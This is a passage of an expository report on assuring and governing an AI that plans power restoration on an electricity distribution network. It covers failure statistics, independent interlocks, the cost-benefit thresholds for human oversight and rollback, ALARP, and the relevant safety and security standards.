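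Formal proof can cover every case at once. An engineer might prove, for example, that the software never sends a closing command to a switch that its database marks as locked. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a proof may contain an error, and that the description it applies to may not match the world. Better tools have reduced the first problem, although in 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. The second problem remains, because if the database doesn't show that a crew has locked a switch, the software can behave exactly as proved and still endanger the crew. Proof is also more useful for simple rules, since "never close a locked switch" is far easier to write in mathematics than "choose a good restoration plan".

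A simple, independent safety layer reduces what the distributor has to show about the AI in the first place. Suppose that, without protection, the AI would energise a line where a crew is working twice a year. The distributor adds an interlock, a device that refuses to close any switch that a crew has locked open. If the interlock fails at most once in 1,000 attempts, then:

2 × 0.001 = 0.002 dangerous closings a year, or one in 500 years

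By the rule of three, engineers need 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the interlock's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. A test bench running one trial a minute can finish them in 50 hours. Unlike the AI, the interlock does only one thing, so engineers can vary the temperature, voltage and wear and be fairly sure they have tested the conditions that matter.

Nuclear engineers took this approach decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines that didn't allow anyone to assume safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend something similar for AI, in which simpler systems guard the parts that engineers can't fully understand, as in Simplex. They concede that a self-driving car's guard may also need AI to perceive the road. A power network has an advantage here because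 its guard can get voltages and the positions of switches from ordinary instruments.

This is the most convincing of the four substitutes for dangerous failures, but it depends on the AI and the interlock failing for different reasons. An engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) recommends that when AI writes both a system and its guardrails, a different AI system should write each, much as programmers shouldn't test their own code. The interlock also doesn't stop plans that are safe but poor, though these are common enough for the distributor to measure directly in customer-minutes.

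### After an update

All these calculations assume the system stays the same, but vendors update AI models. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the repair can make the software. Retraining a model can similarly change its behaviour in situations where nobody meant to change it.

If the vendor updates the model every month, each version runs for only a twelfth of a system-year at the distributor. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 36 dangerous failures a year, which is too high to be useful. Evidence from earlier versions can still count if the distributor shows with tests that the new version gives nearly the same plans as the old one. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) recommends that assurance records carry version numbers and that engineers re-evaluate them when models, tools or the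 range of cases change.

| Change | Evidence it weakens | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Replay, simulation, shadow mode and the live record | Old and new replay cases, simulation, a period in shadow mode and a removal drill |
| New sensors or data format | Anything that relied on the old data, including the monitor | Hardware in the loop and the corrupted-data test |
| New solar farm or line | Simulation and the fallback's settings | Simulation on the new map, with awkward starting states |
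| New control-room screen or staff | Drills | Removal drills |
| New interlock | The bench trials | All 3,000 |

Evidence about the interlock remains valid after a model update as long as the update doesn't change the interlock. This is another reason to rely on a simple safety layer. The distributor could refuse updates to keep its test results valid, but an old version may have security holes. A reasonable compromise is to accept new models twice a year and urgent security patches whenever they arrive, under a contract that keeps the two separate.

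### A short assurance case

Test results become an argument only when someone states what they are meant to support. In an assurance case, that statement is called the claim. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that a useful claim must be explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. A short case for the distributor might look like this, again with illustrative figures.

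| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Outside declared storms, version 4 of the restoration AI, with its interlock, will energise a line where a crew is working less than once in 100 years |
| Argument | The AI rarely proposes such an action, and the interlock blocks nearly all those it does propose |
| Evidence | A year in shadow mode with 2 hazardous plans among 2,000; 3,000 bench trials of the interlock without a failure |
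| Unresolved doubt | The AI and the crews may rely on the same wrong map |

With two hazardous plans observed in a year, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about 6.3 a year. The bench trials indicate that the interlock's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

6.3 × 0.001 = 0.0063 a year, or about once in 160 years

This meets the target with some margin. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the distributor can be at least 90% confident in the result, provided the two failures are independent.

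They may not be. Suppose both hazardous plans in the shadow year came from a switch that was mislabelled on the network map. Crews use that map to decide which switches to lock, so a crew could lock the wrong one, and the interlock would allow the AI to close the switch that should have been locked. If this happened in 1 hazardous case in 100, the rate would be 6.3 × 0.01 = 0.063 a year, or about once in 16 years. More bench trials wouldn't help, because the interlock is working as designed.

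Safety engineers call a doubt like this a defeater, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) is about how to describe and manage them. The distributor should make someone responsible for this one and set a deadline. It could send people to check the switch labels in the field, limit the claim to the lines that have been checked, and require an operator to phone the crew before the AI closes a switch on any other line.

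## Weighing the benefit against the cost of governability

Removing the doubt about mislabelled switches takes money or time. Field checks take crews away from other work, and a phone call before each closing keeps customers waiting. The distributor has to decide which safeguards are worth having, and whether enough of the AI's $1.0 million benefit is left to justify buying it.

### What the safeguards cost

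The table gives an illustrative yearly budget for the restoration AI.

| Cost | What the distributor pays for | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | An engineer who reviews held plans, investigates alarms and updates the inventory | $150,000 |
| Training | Teaching operators how the AI fails and when to override it | $40,000 |
| Spare equipment | Keeping the rule-based automation and old model versions ready | $90,000 |
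| Monitoring | Independent sensors, logs and a second check on plans | $120,000 |
| Drills | Simulator time and overtime for five shift teams | $50,000 |
| Slower action | About forty false holds, each delaying 1,000 customers by four minutes | $50,000 |
| Forgone autonomy | Twelve days a year of switching by hand | $100,000 |
| Total | | $600,000 |

The last two amounts are lost customer-hours priced at $20 each, so they won't appear on any invoice. The distributor could subtract them from the AI's benefit instead of counting them as costs, but it shouldn't do both. It should also leave out anything it would have paid for without the AI. The budget can't cover a second operator's seat, which takes about five people to fill day and night. At $150,000 each, they would cost $750,000, more than everything in the table combined.

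Real figures are scarce. Some of the most detailed are in the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025), which lists estimates that California agencies gave legislators for SB 833, a bill on human oversight of AI that state agencies use in critical infrastructure. The bill was still pending in the state Assembly in May 2026, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1011* (2026), an analysis of a later bill.

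| Agency | First year | Later years | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Technology | $1.8 million | $1.5 million a year | Three positions, a tracking system, training and certification |
| Office of Emergency Services | $4.6 million | $2.6 million a year | Six positions, training, software and security monitoring tools |
| CAL FIRE, the state fire service | No estimate of its own | Perhaps hundreds of thousands to millions | Assessments, reports and any extra staff |
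| All agencies that run such AI | Not given | Perhaps tens of millions a year | Oversight, assessments and reports |

The Office of Emergency Services' later costs are about $430,000 per position, including the tools. At that rate, the distributor's $600,000 would pay for fewer than one and a half positions, so its budget may be optimistic. But the agencies' figures are forecasts, and the agencies had a reason to guess high because they were pricing a duty they might have to carry out. CAL FIRE told legislators that people already oversee its AI tools, but it couldn't say what that costs. An operator in the same position would first have to record the hours its staff spend on oversight.

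The later bill, SB 1011, would have had the California Public Utilities Commission set standards for AI at electricity and gas companies. Its sponsor had it moved to the inactive file in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026). The Senate Committee on Appropriations estimated that the bill would cost the regulator about $1.4 million a year, paid by utility customers. Ten days later, it lowered the estimate to the "high hundreds of thousands" after loosening the bill. For example, utilities would no longer have had to show in a workforce plan that they had enough reviewers. They would still have needed enough staff for meaningful review, so this change would have saved the regulator money without necessarily making oversight cheaper for utilities. Neither estimate includes the utilities' own costs.

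Many of these costs are nearly as high for a smaller operator. A utility with 50,000 customers might gain $100,000 a year from the same AI, which wouldn't pay for the engineer in the first row. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a paper from the British technology trade association techUK, suggests that reusable assurance evidence can cut costs for buyers and suppliers. If twenty small utilities shared one set of simulator tests, each would pay a twentieth of the price. But each would still need its own drills, and some would do better to buy the rule-based system.

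### Two thresholds

The decision depends on five quantities, with illustrative values for the distributor:

- B is the AI's yearly benefit over the best non-AI option, here rule-based automation: $1.0 million.
- G is the yearly cost of governability: $0.6 million.
- p is the chance in any year that the AI causes a serious event.
- L0 is the loss from that event without rollback. If 250,000 customers lose power for 12 hours, at $20 per customer-hour, it is $60 million.
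- L1 is the loss with rollback. The same customers lose power for one hour, which costs $5 million.

If rule-based automation scores zero, the two ways of using the AI score:

AI without governability = B − p × L0

AI with governability = B − G − p × L1

Governability pays if the second score is higher than the first. B cancels out, which leaves p × (L0 − L1) > G. The left side is the loss that rollback prevents in an average year. Rearranged, the condition is:

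p > G ÷ (L0 − L1) = 0.6 ÷ 55 = 1.1%

Governed AI beats the rules if its score is above zero:

p < (B − G) ÷ L1 = 0.4 ÷ 5 = 8%

Governed AI is the best choice if the distributor expects a serious event between once every 12.5 years and once every 92 years.

| p | AI without governability | AI with governability | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +$700,000 | +$375,000 | AI without governability |
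| 1% | +$400,000 | +$350,000 | AI without governability |
| 3% | −$800,000 | +$250,000 | AI with governability |
| 5% | −$2,000,000 | +$150,000 | AI with governability |
| 10% | −$5,000,000 | −$100,000 | Rule-based automation |

Unnecessary governability wastes at most $0.6 million a year, but leaving it out when p is 5% makes the distributor $2.15 million a year worse off on average.

Governed AI isn't always the best choice for some value of p. AI without governability beats the rules when p is below B ÷ L0, or 1.7%. If G is high enough, governability starts to pay only at a value of p where the rules are already better than either kind of AI. To avoid this, the distributor needs:

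G < B × (1 − L1 ÷ L0) = 1.0 × 11/12 = $0.92 million

In other words, governability may cost at most the same share of the benefit as the share of the loss it prevents.

These simplified formulas assume one size of event and the same p with and without safeguards. In practice, a monitor should stop some bad plans, and a poorly executed transfer to the fallback could itself cause an outage. The example also assumes that the AI costs no more to buy and run than the rules. If it costs $200,000 more a year, B falls to $0.8 million and the upper limit halves to 4%.

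### When rollback fails or approval is slow

L1 assumes that rollback always works. If it works only 90% of the time, the average loss from an event is:

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60 = $10.5 million

The upper limit then falls from 8% to 3.8% (0.4 ÷ 10.5), while the lower limit rises slightly to 1.2%. After thirty successful drills, the best estimate of the failure rate is about 3%, which would put the upper limit at 6%. If rollback works less than about 65% of the time, governed AI is never the best option.

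Slow approval reduces B. If delays remove 40% of it, the remaining $0.6 million only just covers G, and governed AI does worse than the rules at any p above zero. About 300 four-minute waits for 1,000 customers would be enough to lose that $400,000, as would seven of the three-hour waits that a queue can cause in a storm.

A loss of this size seems realistic. In the U.S. Department of Energy's figures, utilities that required approval achieved a reduction in customer-minutes about 11% smaller than those with automatic switching. If the AI's total saving shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from 150,000 customer-hours to 133,000. The rules need no approval and would still save 100,000. The AI's advantage would fall by a third, from 50,000 customer-hours to 33,000, leaving only about $60,000 of yearly benefit after subtracting G.

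SB 833 had an exception for cases like this, which let agencies review an AI's actions periodically if prior approval would be "substantially disruptive" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 833*, 2025). Periodic review doesn't keep customers waiting, but it can't stop the AI from closing a switch when that is dangerous, so the distributor could use it only for opening switches.

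The more a buyer values an AI's ability to work independently, the more of its benefit they lose by requiring approval. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act suit agents poorly because agents are meant to work with little human involvement. An agent that has to wait for approval at every step may have little advantage over ordinary software. That could be a reason to relax the duties or, equally, to buy ordinary software for high-consequence tasks on a power network.

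### When nobody knows p

Showing with 95% confidence that p is below 1.1% takes about 275 failure-free system-years by the rule of three, so an operator can rarely know that governability is unnecessary. It is also hard to prove that governed AI beats the rules, because showing that p is below 8% takes about 37 failure-free system-years, or 79 if rollback works only 90% of the time.

Although p is a guess, the method is still useful because the distributor only needs to judge which side of each threshold p is on. Two engineers who put p at 2% and 6% should make the same choice. If their estimates run from 0.5% to 15%, the method can't determine the choice, and the distributor should keep the AI in shadow mode or give it less authority until the range narrows.

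Insurers already price events whose probability nobody can measure. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The detailed scenario would be the useful part for the distributor, because working out who loses power and for how long gives L0 and L1 without p, whereas the price still depends on someone's guess at the probability.

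An insurer's quote to cover the AI would give the distributor an outside estimate of p, but the distributor may have trouble getting one. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes insurers pulling back from AI. A refusal to insure is weak evidence that p is high, because the insurer may instead fear that one faulty model would bring claims from all its customers on the same day.

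### Rare catastrophes

The thresholds assume a single size of event, so they may not account for the worst one. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the AI damages enough equipment to leave all 500,000 customers without power for five days. At $20 per customer-hour, the loss would be $1.2 billion, an average of $1.2 million a year. That exceeds B, so if rollback can't shorten the blackout, the distributor should choose the rules even if p is zero. If rollback can shorten it to one day, the average yearly loss falls to $240,000, and governed AI is still the better choice as long as p is below 3.2%.

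A single scenario that has never happened can therefore decide the result. Sharma and Pursiainen's argument about systemic surprise is a reason to include such scenarios, because it implies that thousands of ordinary faults provide little reassurance. The $20 figure is probably also too low for a five-day blackout, when water pumps and hospital generators may start to fail.

Major blackouts also happen without AI, as in Ohio in 2003 and Ukraine in 2015, and AI might shorten some of them by speeding up restoration. The distributor should weigh this benefit against the risk that AI causes or worsens a blackout, but it will have little evidence about either.

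Limiting what the AI can reach may be more useful than arguing about a 1 in 1,000 chance. If a separate device prevents the AI from affecting more than 20,000 customers at once, a 12-hour outage costs $4.8 million instead of $60 million, and a one-hour outage costs $0.4 million. The rest of the governability budget is then worth spending only if p is above about 14%. A cheap limit can therefore replace much of the expensive supervision, at least as protection against lost supply. The limit doesn't protect a crew working on the line, and it fails if the same software error affects district after district.

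### Losses that fall on customers

The calculation includes everyone's losses, but the distributor may bear only some of them. If it bore a tenth of the customers' loss, governability would save the company $5.5 million per event instead of $55 million. Governability would then be worth its cost to the company only if p is above 11%, although it is worth its cost to society if p is above 1.1%.

The usual statistics can make this worse because they exclude major event days. A 12-hour outage for half the customers adds 360 minutes to SAIDI, far above the threshold of about 2.4 minutes in the earlier example, so they would leave it out. A regulator that based bonuses on those figures would reward the distributor for the six minutes the AI saves each customer in a year without counting the 360 minutes of outage it caused.

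Mukunda's opinion column *Americans are better preppers than their government* describes the same pattern in disaster protection, where the people who profit from an investment are often not the ones who suffer the losses. Cholera killed 10,738 people in London in 1854, but new sewers still went unfunded. In the summer of 1858, the smell of the Thames reached Parliament, and a bill to pay for the sewers became law in 18 days.

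Mukunda also cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that each dollar spent on flood protection would prevent $3 to $4 of damage over 30 years. If p is 3%, each dollar the distributor spends on governability prevents $2.75 of losses. The comparison is loose because AI failures on power networks lack the long record that floods have.

The distributor should count customers' losses in its decision, whoever pays for them, and a regulator can encourage this by counting AI-caused outages in full. Customers are also likely to pay for the safeguards through their bills. In the example, governability costs $1.20 per customer a year and the AI's extra minutes are worth $2.00. Individual customers can differ greatly from that average, since someone who relies on a ventilator at home has far more to lose in a 12-hour outage than most people gain from six minutes.

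### Holding back a useful system

Safeguards take time to build, and customers go without the AI's benefit in the meantime. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026) records opponents' argument that rules might impede AI that helps utilities. It also reports early results suggesting that AI tools reduce wildfires started by utility equipment and alert emergency crews sooner. Delaying such a tool by a month during fire season could lead to deaths.

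This objection is strongest for tools that only observe. A camera system that looks for smoke can't open a breaker, and if it misses a fire, the public is no worse off than before, as long as people still watch for fires too. It needs few safeguards, so there is little reason to hold it back.

The objection is weaker for switching. If the safeguards will take a year to build and p is 3%, running the AI without them that year would leave the distributor $800,000 worse off on average than using the rules, so it should wait. Running the AI without waiting for the safeguards makes sense only if p is below 1.7%. If the safeguards are ready and only paperwork is delaying the AI, each month of delay costs about $21,000 at the same p.

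Badly drawn rules can also burden systems that aren't the problem. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 1011 defined AI so broadly that it would probably cover outage management systems that utilities have used for decades. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses suggests that the regulator may need to set the level of human review case by case. That would avoid some of this burden but take more of the regulator's time.

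### As low as reasonably practicable

Averaging gains and losses can justify exposing a few people to serious danger for a small benefit to everyone else. British safety law is stricter and requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The measure may therefore be compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents.

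The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorted risks into three broad bands in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It generally considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, unacceptable whatever the benefit. It regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, a risk is tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

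In the assurance case, the AI would energise a line where a crew is working about 0.0063 times a year, or 0.063 times if the switch labels are sometimes wrong. If each such event kills one worker and 300 line workers share the risk equally, the yearly risk to each is about 1 in 48,000 with correct labels and 1 in 4,800 with labels that are sometimes wrong. Both are in the middle band, so the distributor has to ask what more it could reasonably do.

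Checking the labels would prevent about 0.057 deaths a year. If the distributor values preventing a death at $10 million, the checks are worth $570,000 a year. If it treats costs above three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, it should be willing to pay up to $1.7 million a year. The law sets no fixed multiple, and the accident rates are cautious upper bounds. Even so, a check costing $200,000 would fall well below that limit.

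Dropping the AI is also a safety measure, and it would cost the distributor at most $400,000 a year in lost net benefit. If the labels are unchecked, the AI's risk to crews is valued at $630,000 a year, so the distributor should fix the labels or drop the AI. Correct labels reduce that risk to $63,000 a year, and dropping the AI would then cost about six times as much as the risk it removes. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is grossly disproportionate.

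The same multiple, if set at three, would lower the threshold for governability to 0.6 ÷ (3 × 55) = 0.36%, and showing that p is below that would take about 825 failure-free years. But the multiple exists to protect life and health, so the distributor shouldn't apply it to ordinary lost supply.

### The value of being able to go back

The thresholds treat the decision as final, although the distributor will learn more about the AI over time. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop land when the development can't be undone. They showed that comparing average costs and benefits makes development look too attractive if people will learn more later, because the comparison leaves out the value of being able to act on what they learn. This is true even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

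Suppose the distributor's engineers are 95% sure that p is 0.5% but think there is a 5% chance that it is 10%. The average value of p is just under 1%, slightly below the threshold for governability. Ungoverned AI then scores an average of $415,000 a year and governed AI $351,000, so leaving out the safeguards seems to save $64,000 a year.

Suppose the distributor will learn the true value of p after a year. If it has kept the safeguards and the old automation, it can drop the safeguards if p is low or go back to the old automation if p is high. If it has scrapped the old automation and needs a year to rebuild it, it must run the AI for another year if p is high, losing $5 million on average. A 5% chance of that is an expected loss of $250,000. Keeping the choice open for the first year costs $64,000 and saves that $250,000.

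The result depends on the distributor learning something. A year without a serious event would lower the engineers' 5% only to about 4.5%, because even a system with a p of 10% gets through most years safely. The distributor would have to learn from near misses, inspections or other utilities' failures. If it expects to learn little from these, it should put little value on keeping the choice open.

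### Whether waiting makes it too expensive

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) apply a similar argument to all American infrastructure in *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They want operators and governments to build in resilience now, before it becomes "both difficult and prohibitively costly to reverse course or fix problems". They expect AI to gradually replace workers, which would increase reliance on it and leave people fewer chances to intervene. AI also depends on the power, water and telecommunications that it helps to run. They think the current investment boom can pay for resilience measures, but that the opportunity won't last.

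They compare the situation with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The comparison makes it believable that acting early costs less, but it doesn't show how much less. Some of the later cost came from new kinds of attack, and a utility that had spent heavily in 1995 might have bought the wrong defences. The SC Media commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* also asserts that adding security afterwards multiplies the cost.

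The distributor can test the claim on its own figures. If p is above 1.1%, putting off governability loses money even if adding it later costs nothing extra, so the distributor doesn't need the Carnegie argument. The argument matters if p seems low now but may rise, for example because the AI gets more authority. At a p of 0.5%, the distributor saves $325,000 a year by waiting, or $975,000 over three years. If there is a 30% chance that it will need governability after that, adding it now pays only if adding it later would cost over $3.25 million extra.

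That is more than five times the yearly budget, which seems too high for logs and monitoring software. Those may get cheaper, and an early buyer may have to replace them once standards settle. The claim is much more convincing for things that disappear when nobody maintains them. The distributor can buy a logging system in 2029, but by then the operators who planned restorations by hand may have retired, the old automation may no longer match the network, and the vendor may see no reason to renegotiate the contract.

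Pendleton and colleagues are therefore probably right about part of the cost. The spare equipment, the drills and the days of manual switching would be the hardest items in the distributor's budget to rebuild, and together they cost $240,000 of the $600,000. A distributor with good reason to think p is low could pay for those now, negotiate the contract terms before signing, and put off the rest.

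## Technical standards for assurance

After choosing its safeguards, a distributor has to convince an assessor that they are good enough. A vendor may offer a certificate as proof, which might cover a safety device, a company's management or a product's security. None of these certificates is enough to establish that the restoration AI as a whole is safe to run on the distributor's network.

The status of a document matters as much as its subject. If a standard is certifiable, an independent body can check a product or organisation against fixed requirements and issue a certificate. An advisory document offers methods or questions, so a company can follow it but can't pass or fail it. A draft may still change. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, also publish technical reports, which contain only information, and technical specifications, which can contain requirements but reflect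 less agreement than a full international standard.

### How often a safety function may fail

IEC 61508 is the general, certifiable standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment such as relays and interlocks acting correctly. Engineers estimate how dangerous a hazard would be without protection, then work out how much a safety function must reduce the risk. The required reduction determines the safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and each level has a numerical failure target, as the software company itemis explains.

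| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failing when needed | Often needed: dangerous failures per hour | The hourly rate as an average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

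The equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs gives the dividing line between "rarely" and "often" as one demand a year. This affects the distributor's interlock, which stops the AI from closing a switch that a crew has locked open. In shadow mode the AI proposed two hazardous plans in a year, so the interlock counts as often needed. The distributor wants fewer than one such accident in 100 years:

0.01 a year ÷ 8,760 hours = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour

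That is in the range for SIL 1. An assessor who mistakenly used the other column would divide 0.01 by two demands a year, get a permitted failure chance of 1 in 200, and ask for SIL 2. A vendor's claim of SIL 2 therefore means little unless the vendor says which column it used.

The distributor's assurance case put the accident rate at no more than 0.0063 a year, or 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which meets the target. Mislabelled switches could make the rate ten times higher without invalidating the interlock's certificate.

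For a function that rarely acts, the failure chance also depends on how often someone tests it. Take a relay that disconnects load when voltage falls, which might have to act once in five years. Suppose it develops a hidden fault once in 200 years on average. A fault arises, on average, halfway between two tests, so:

chance of failing when needed ≈ fault rate × time between tests ÷ 2

If the relay is tested every year, its average probability of failing on demand is 0.005 × 1 ÷ 2, or 1 in 400, which is good enough for SIL 2. Testing it only every ten years raises that probability to 1 in 40, which is good enough only for SIL 1. The 50 hours of bench trials on the interlock can't show how it ages, so it also needs regular tests in service.

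A safety integrity level (SIL) requires rigorous design and checking as well as a good failure rate. Higher levels require more rigor and may require redundant hardware. Design and checking matter most for software, which doesn't wear out but can contain design errors from the start. IEC 61508 grades software techniques by level instead of requiring a measured failure rate.

The 2010 edition has very little on AI. Its list of software techniques includes AI for correcting faults, which it marks "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4 and gives no recommendation for or against at SIL 1. A team can still use a technique marked "not recommended", but it should document its reasons and agree them with the assessor. The entry predates the neural networks that vendors now sell. It concerns AI inside safety software, so it doesn't prohibit the distributor from using AI to plan switching.

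As itemis explains, a SIL applies to an individual safety function, not to the whole system. A vendor can truthfully advertise that its AI runs on a SIL 3 controller even if the certificate covers only the controller's shutdown function. The assessor should ask for the certificate and check which function it covers.

### Keeping the AI outside the safety function

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), better known as TR 5469, addresses the gap more directly. As a technical report, it is advisory. It covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions, and how much the distributor has to prove depends on which one is used.

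| Arrangement | At the distributor | What the assessor would need |
|---|---|---|
| AI inside the safety function | A neural network decides whether a line is safe to energise | Evidence that the network itself rarely makes a dangerous mistake |
| A non-AI safety function around AI-controlled equipment | The AI plans the switching and the interlock blocks forbidden commands | Evidence about the interlock and its independence from the AI |
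| AI that helps to design a safety function | A model proposes relay settings | An engineer's check of the settings, made without the model |

The middle arrangement is the most practical for now. The distributor can apply IEC 61508 to the interlock in the ordinary way, but only for dangers that a simple device can detect. A locked switch is easy to detect, but a plan that would leave the hospital without a second supply is much harder.

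An AI outside the safety function can still affect safety by changing how often that function has to act. TR 5469 treats this indirect influence as a separate category. Suppose version 5 of the restoration AI proposes 20 dangerous closings a year instead of 2. If the interlock fails once in 1,000 attempts, accidents go from one in 500 years to one in 50, which misses the target even though the interlock is unchanged. The distributor should therefore keep counting blocked commands after an update and treat a sharp rise as a fault in the AI.

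TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I with existing safety standards. Those standards don't fully cover Class II, but engineers can identify the properties the AI needs and find methods to support them. They can't yet do that for Class III. A short decision tree that an engineer can read might count as Class I, while a large language model would be hard to place anywhere but Class III.

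ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, in three parts. Part 1, which entered the work programme in May 2024, will contain the requirements. Part 2 gives guidance, including on conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The series applies to all types of AI, with specific detail on machine learning, and includes general considerations on how security threats can affect safety.

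Part 1 could eventually give assessors more definite criteria to check than TR 5469 does. Until it is published, a vendor's claim that its product "complies with 22440" can only refer to a draft, and the distributor should ask which one.

All these documents are mainly about harm to people and the environment. An AI that cuts power to half the city may not trigger any safety function, so the distributor needs separate evidence that service will continue.

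### Observing the AI and taking control

ISO/IEC TS 8200, the specification on controllability, is closer to what an operator needs to intervene. Sharma and Pursiainen say it emphasises observability, transfer of control, reaction to uncertainty, and verification of controllability. It is published, and companies can adopt it voluntarily. An assessor can use it to conclude that someone or something outside the AI can see and change the AI's state.

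Monitoring an AI requires more states than "running" and "stopped". The distributor's controller would need to distinguish an AI that is idle from one that is waiting for approval, halfway through a plan, or out of contact with a substation. If the screen shows "running" for the last three, an operator who takes over won't know which switches have already moved.

Taking over control requires time and effort. For a few seconds during the transfer, the AI may register the handover as complete before the fallback has accepted it, leaving nobody in control of the network. The opposite fault is two controllers sending commands at once, so that the fallback opens a switch and the AI closes it again. A good procedure specifies who is in control at each moment and what the equipment does if the handover stalls.

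Verifying these arrangements means testing each transfer of control away from the AI. If the restoration AI has six operating states and three controllers can take over from it (an operator, the rule-based automation and a local switch at the substation), there are 18 transfers to test. A vendor's demonstration usually covers only the easiest one, in which the operator stops an idle AI.

Sharma and Pursiainen infer from TS 8200 that greater autonomy is acceptable only where the system can transfer control in a timely way. TS 8200 is meant for AI systems of every kind, so it can't set a transfer time that would suit both a warehouse robot and a substation. The time limit has to be based on the equipment, as it was for the overloaded transformer.

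### Management and security certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a certifiable standard that sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI. A certified organisation has to assess the risks and impacts of its AI, choose controls, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An assessor can conclude that someone at the distributor is responsible for the restoration AI and that incidents lead to a review.

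An auditor might well see a written rollback procedure and the minutes of the meeting that approved it. But the distributor could satisfy every requirement with a procedure that takes 22 minutes, even if the transformer it is meant to protect would fail after 20. Certificates typically run for three years, with surveillance audits in between. A vendor that updates its model every month would release 36 versions in that time, and the auditor wouldn't test a rollback from each one.

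IEC 62443 is a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Independent bodies certify products, systems and suppliers' development processes against parts of it. Engineers divide a control system into zones and decide what kind of threat each zone must withstand, from accidental misuse (security level 1) to an attack by a specialist team with extensive resources (level 4). These security levels are unrelated to safety integrity levels (SILs), though both run from 1 to 4 and may appear in the same sales material.

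Some of the requirements in IEC 62443 are close to rollback. A control system should be able to put its outputs in a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation, and to return to a known secure state after a disruption. An assessor can use compliance with these requirements as evidence that the distributor can restore a clean configuration. However, a clean configuration may be the wrong one if the network has changed since it was saved.

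ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems as a technical specification in 2025 and later made them a European standard, EN 304 223. The requirements address threats that older security standards barely covered, such as tampering with training data. They also require organisations that operate AI to be able to restore a known good state. Compliance is voluntary, and the European Union's AI Act relies on separate harmonised standards.

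All three cover some of what rollback needs: someone in charge, protected copies and a recovery plan. Whether a particular rollback works depends on the model version, the switch positions at the time and how quickly the staff on duty react. An assessor can observe these in a drill, but a certificate doesn't show them.

### Guidance written for infrastructure

NIST's planned *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* is the document furthest from completion. NIST issued the concept note (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) on 7 April 2026. The profile will apply NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure. It aims to address the need for deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation, and to help operators state their requirements to vendors.

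Several of the note's examples would suit the distributor. One is an optimisation system that degrades gracefully in bad conditions and alerts its supervisors. Another is a plant monitor that watches for conditions outside the range in which engineers have verified it. But the note sets no requirements or thresholds, and NIST is still asking operators for use cases, "points of pain" and existing policies that need reinterpreting for AI.

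In June 2026 NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed the concept note as the latest step and the underlying framework as under revision. An operator looking for a later draft of the infrastructure profile may find two other NIST documents that cover overlapping subjects but are separate from it. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (NIST, 2026) is a draft revision of NIST's general OT security guide, open for comment from 21 September to 30 November. The Cyber AI Profile (NIST, 2025) is a preliminary draft that covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI.

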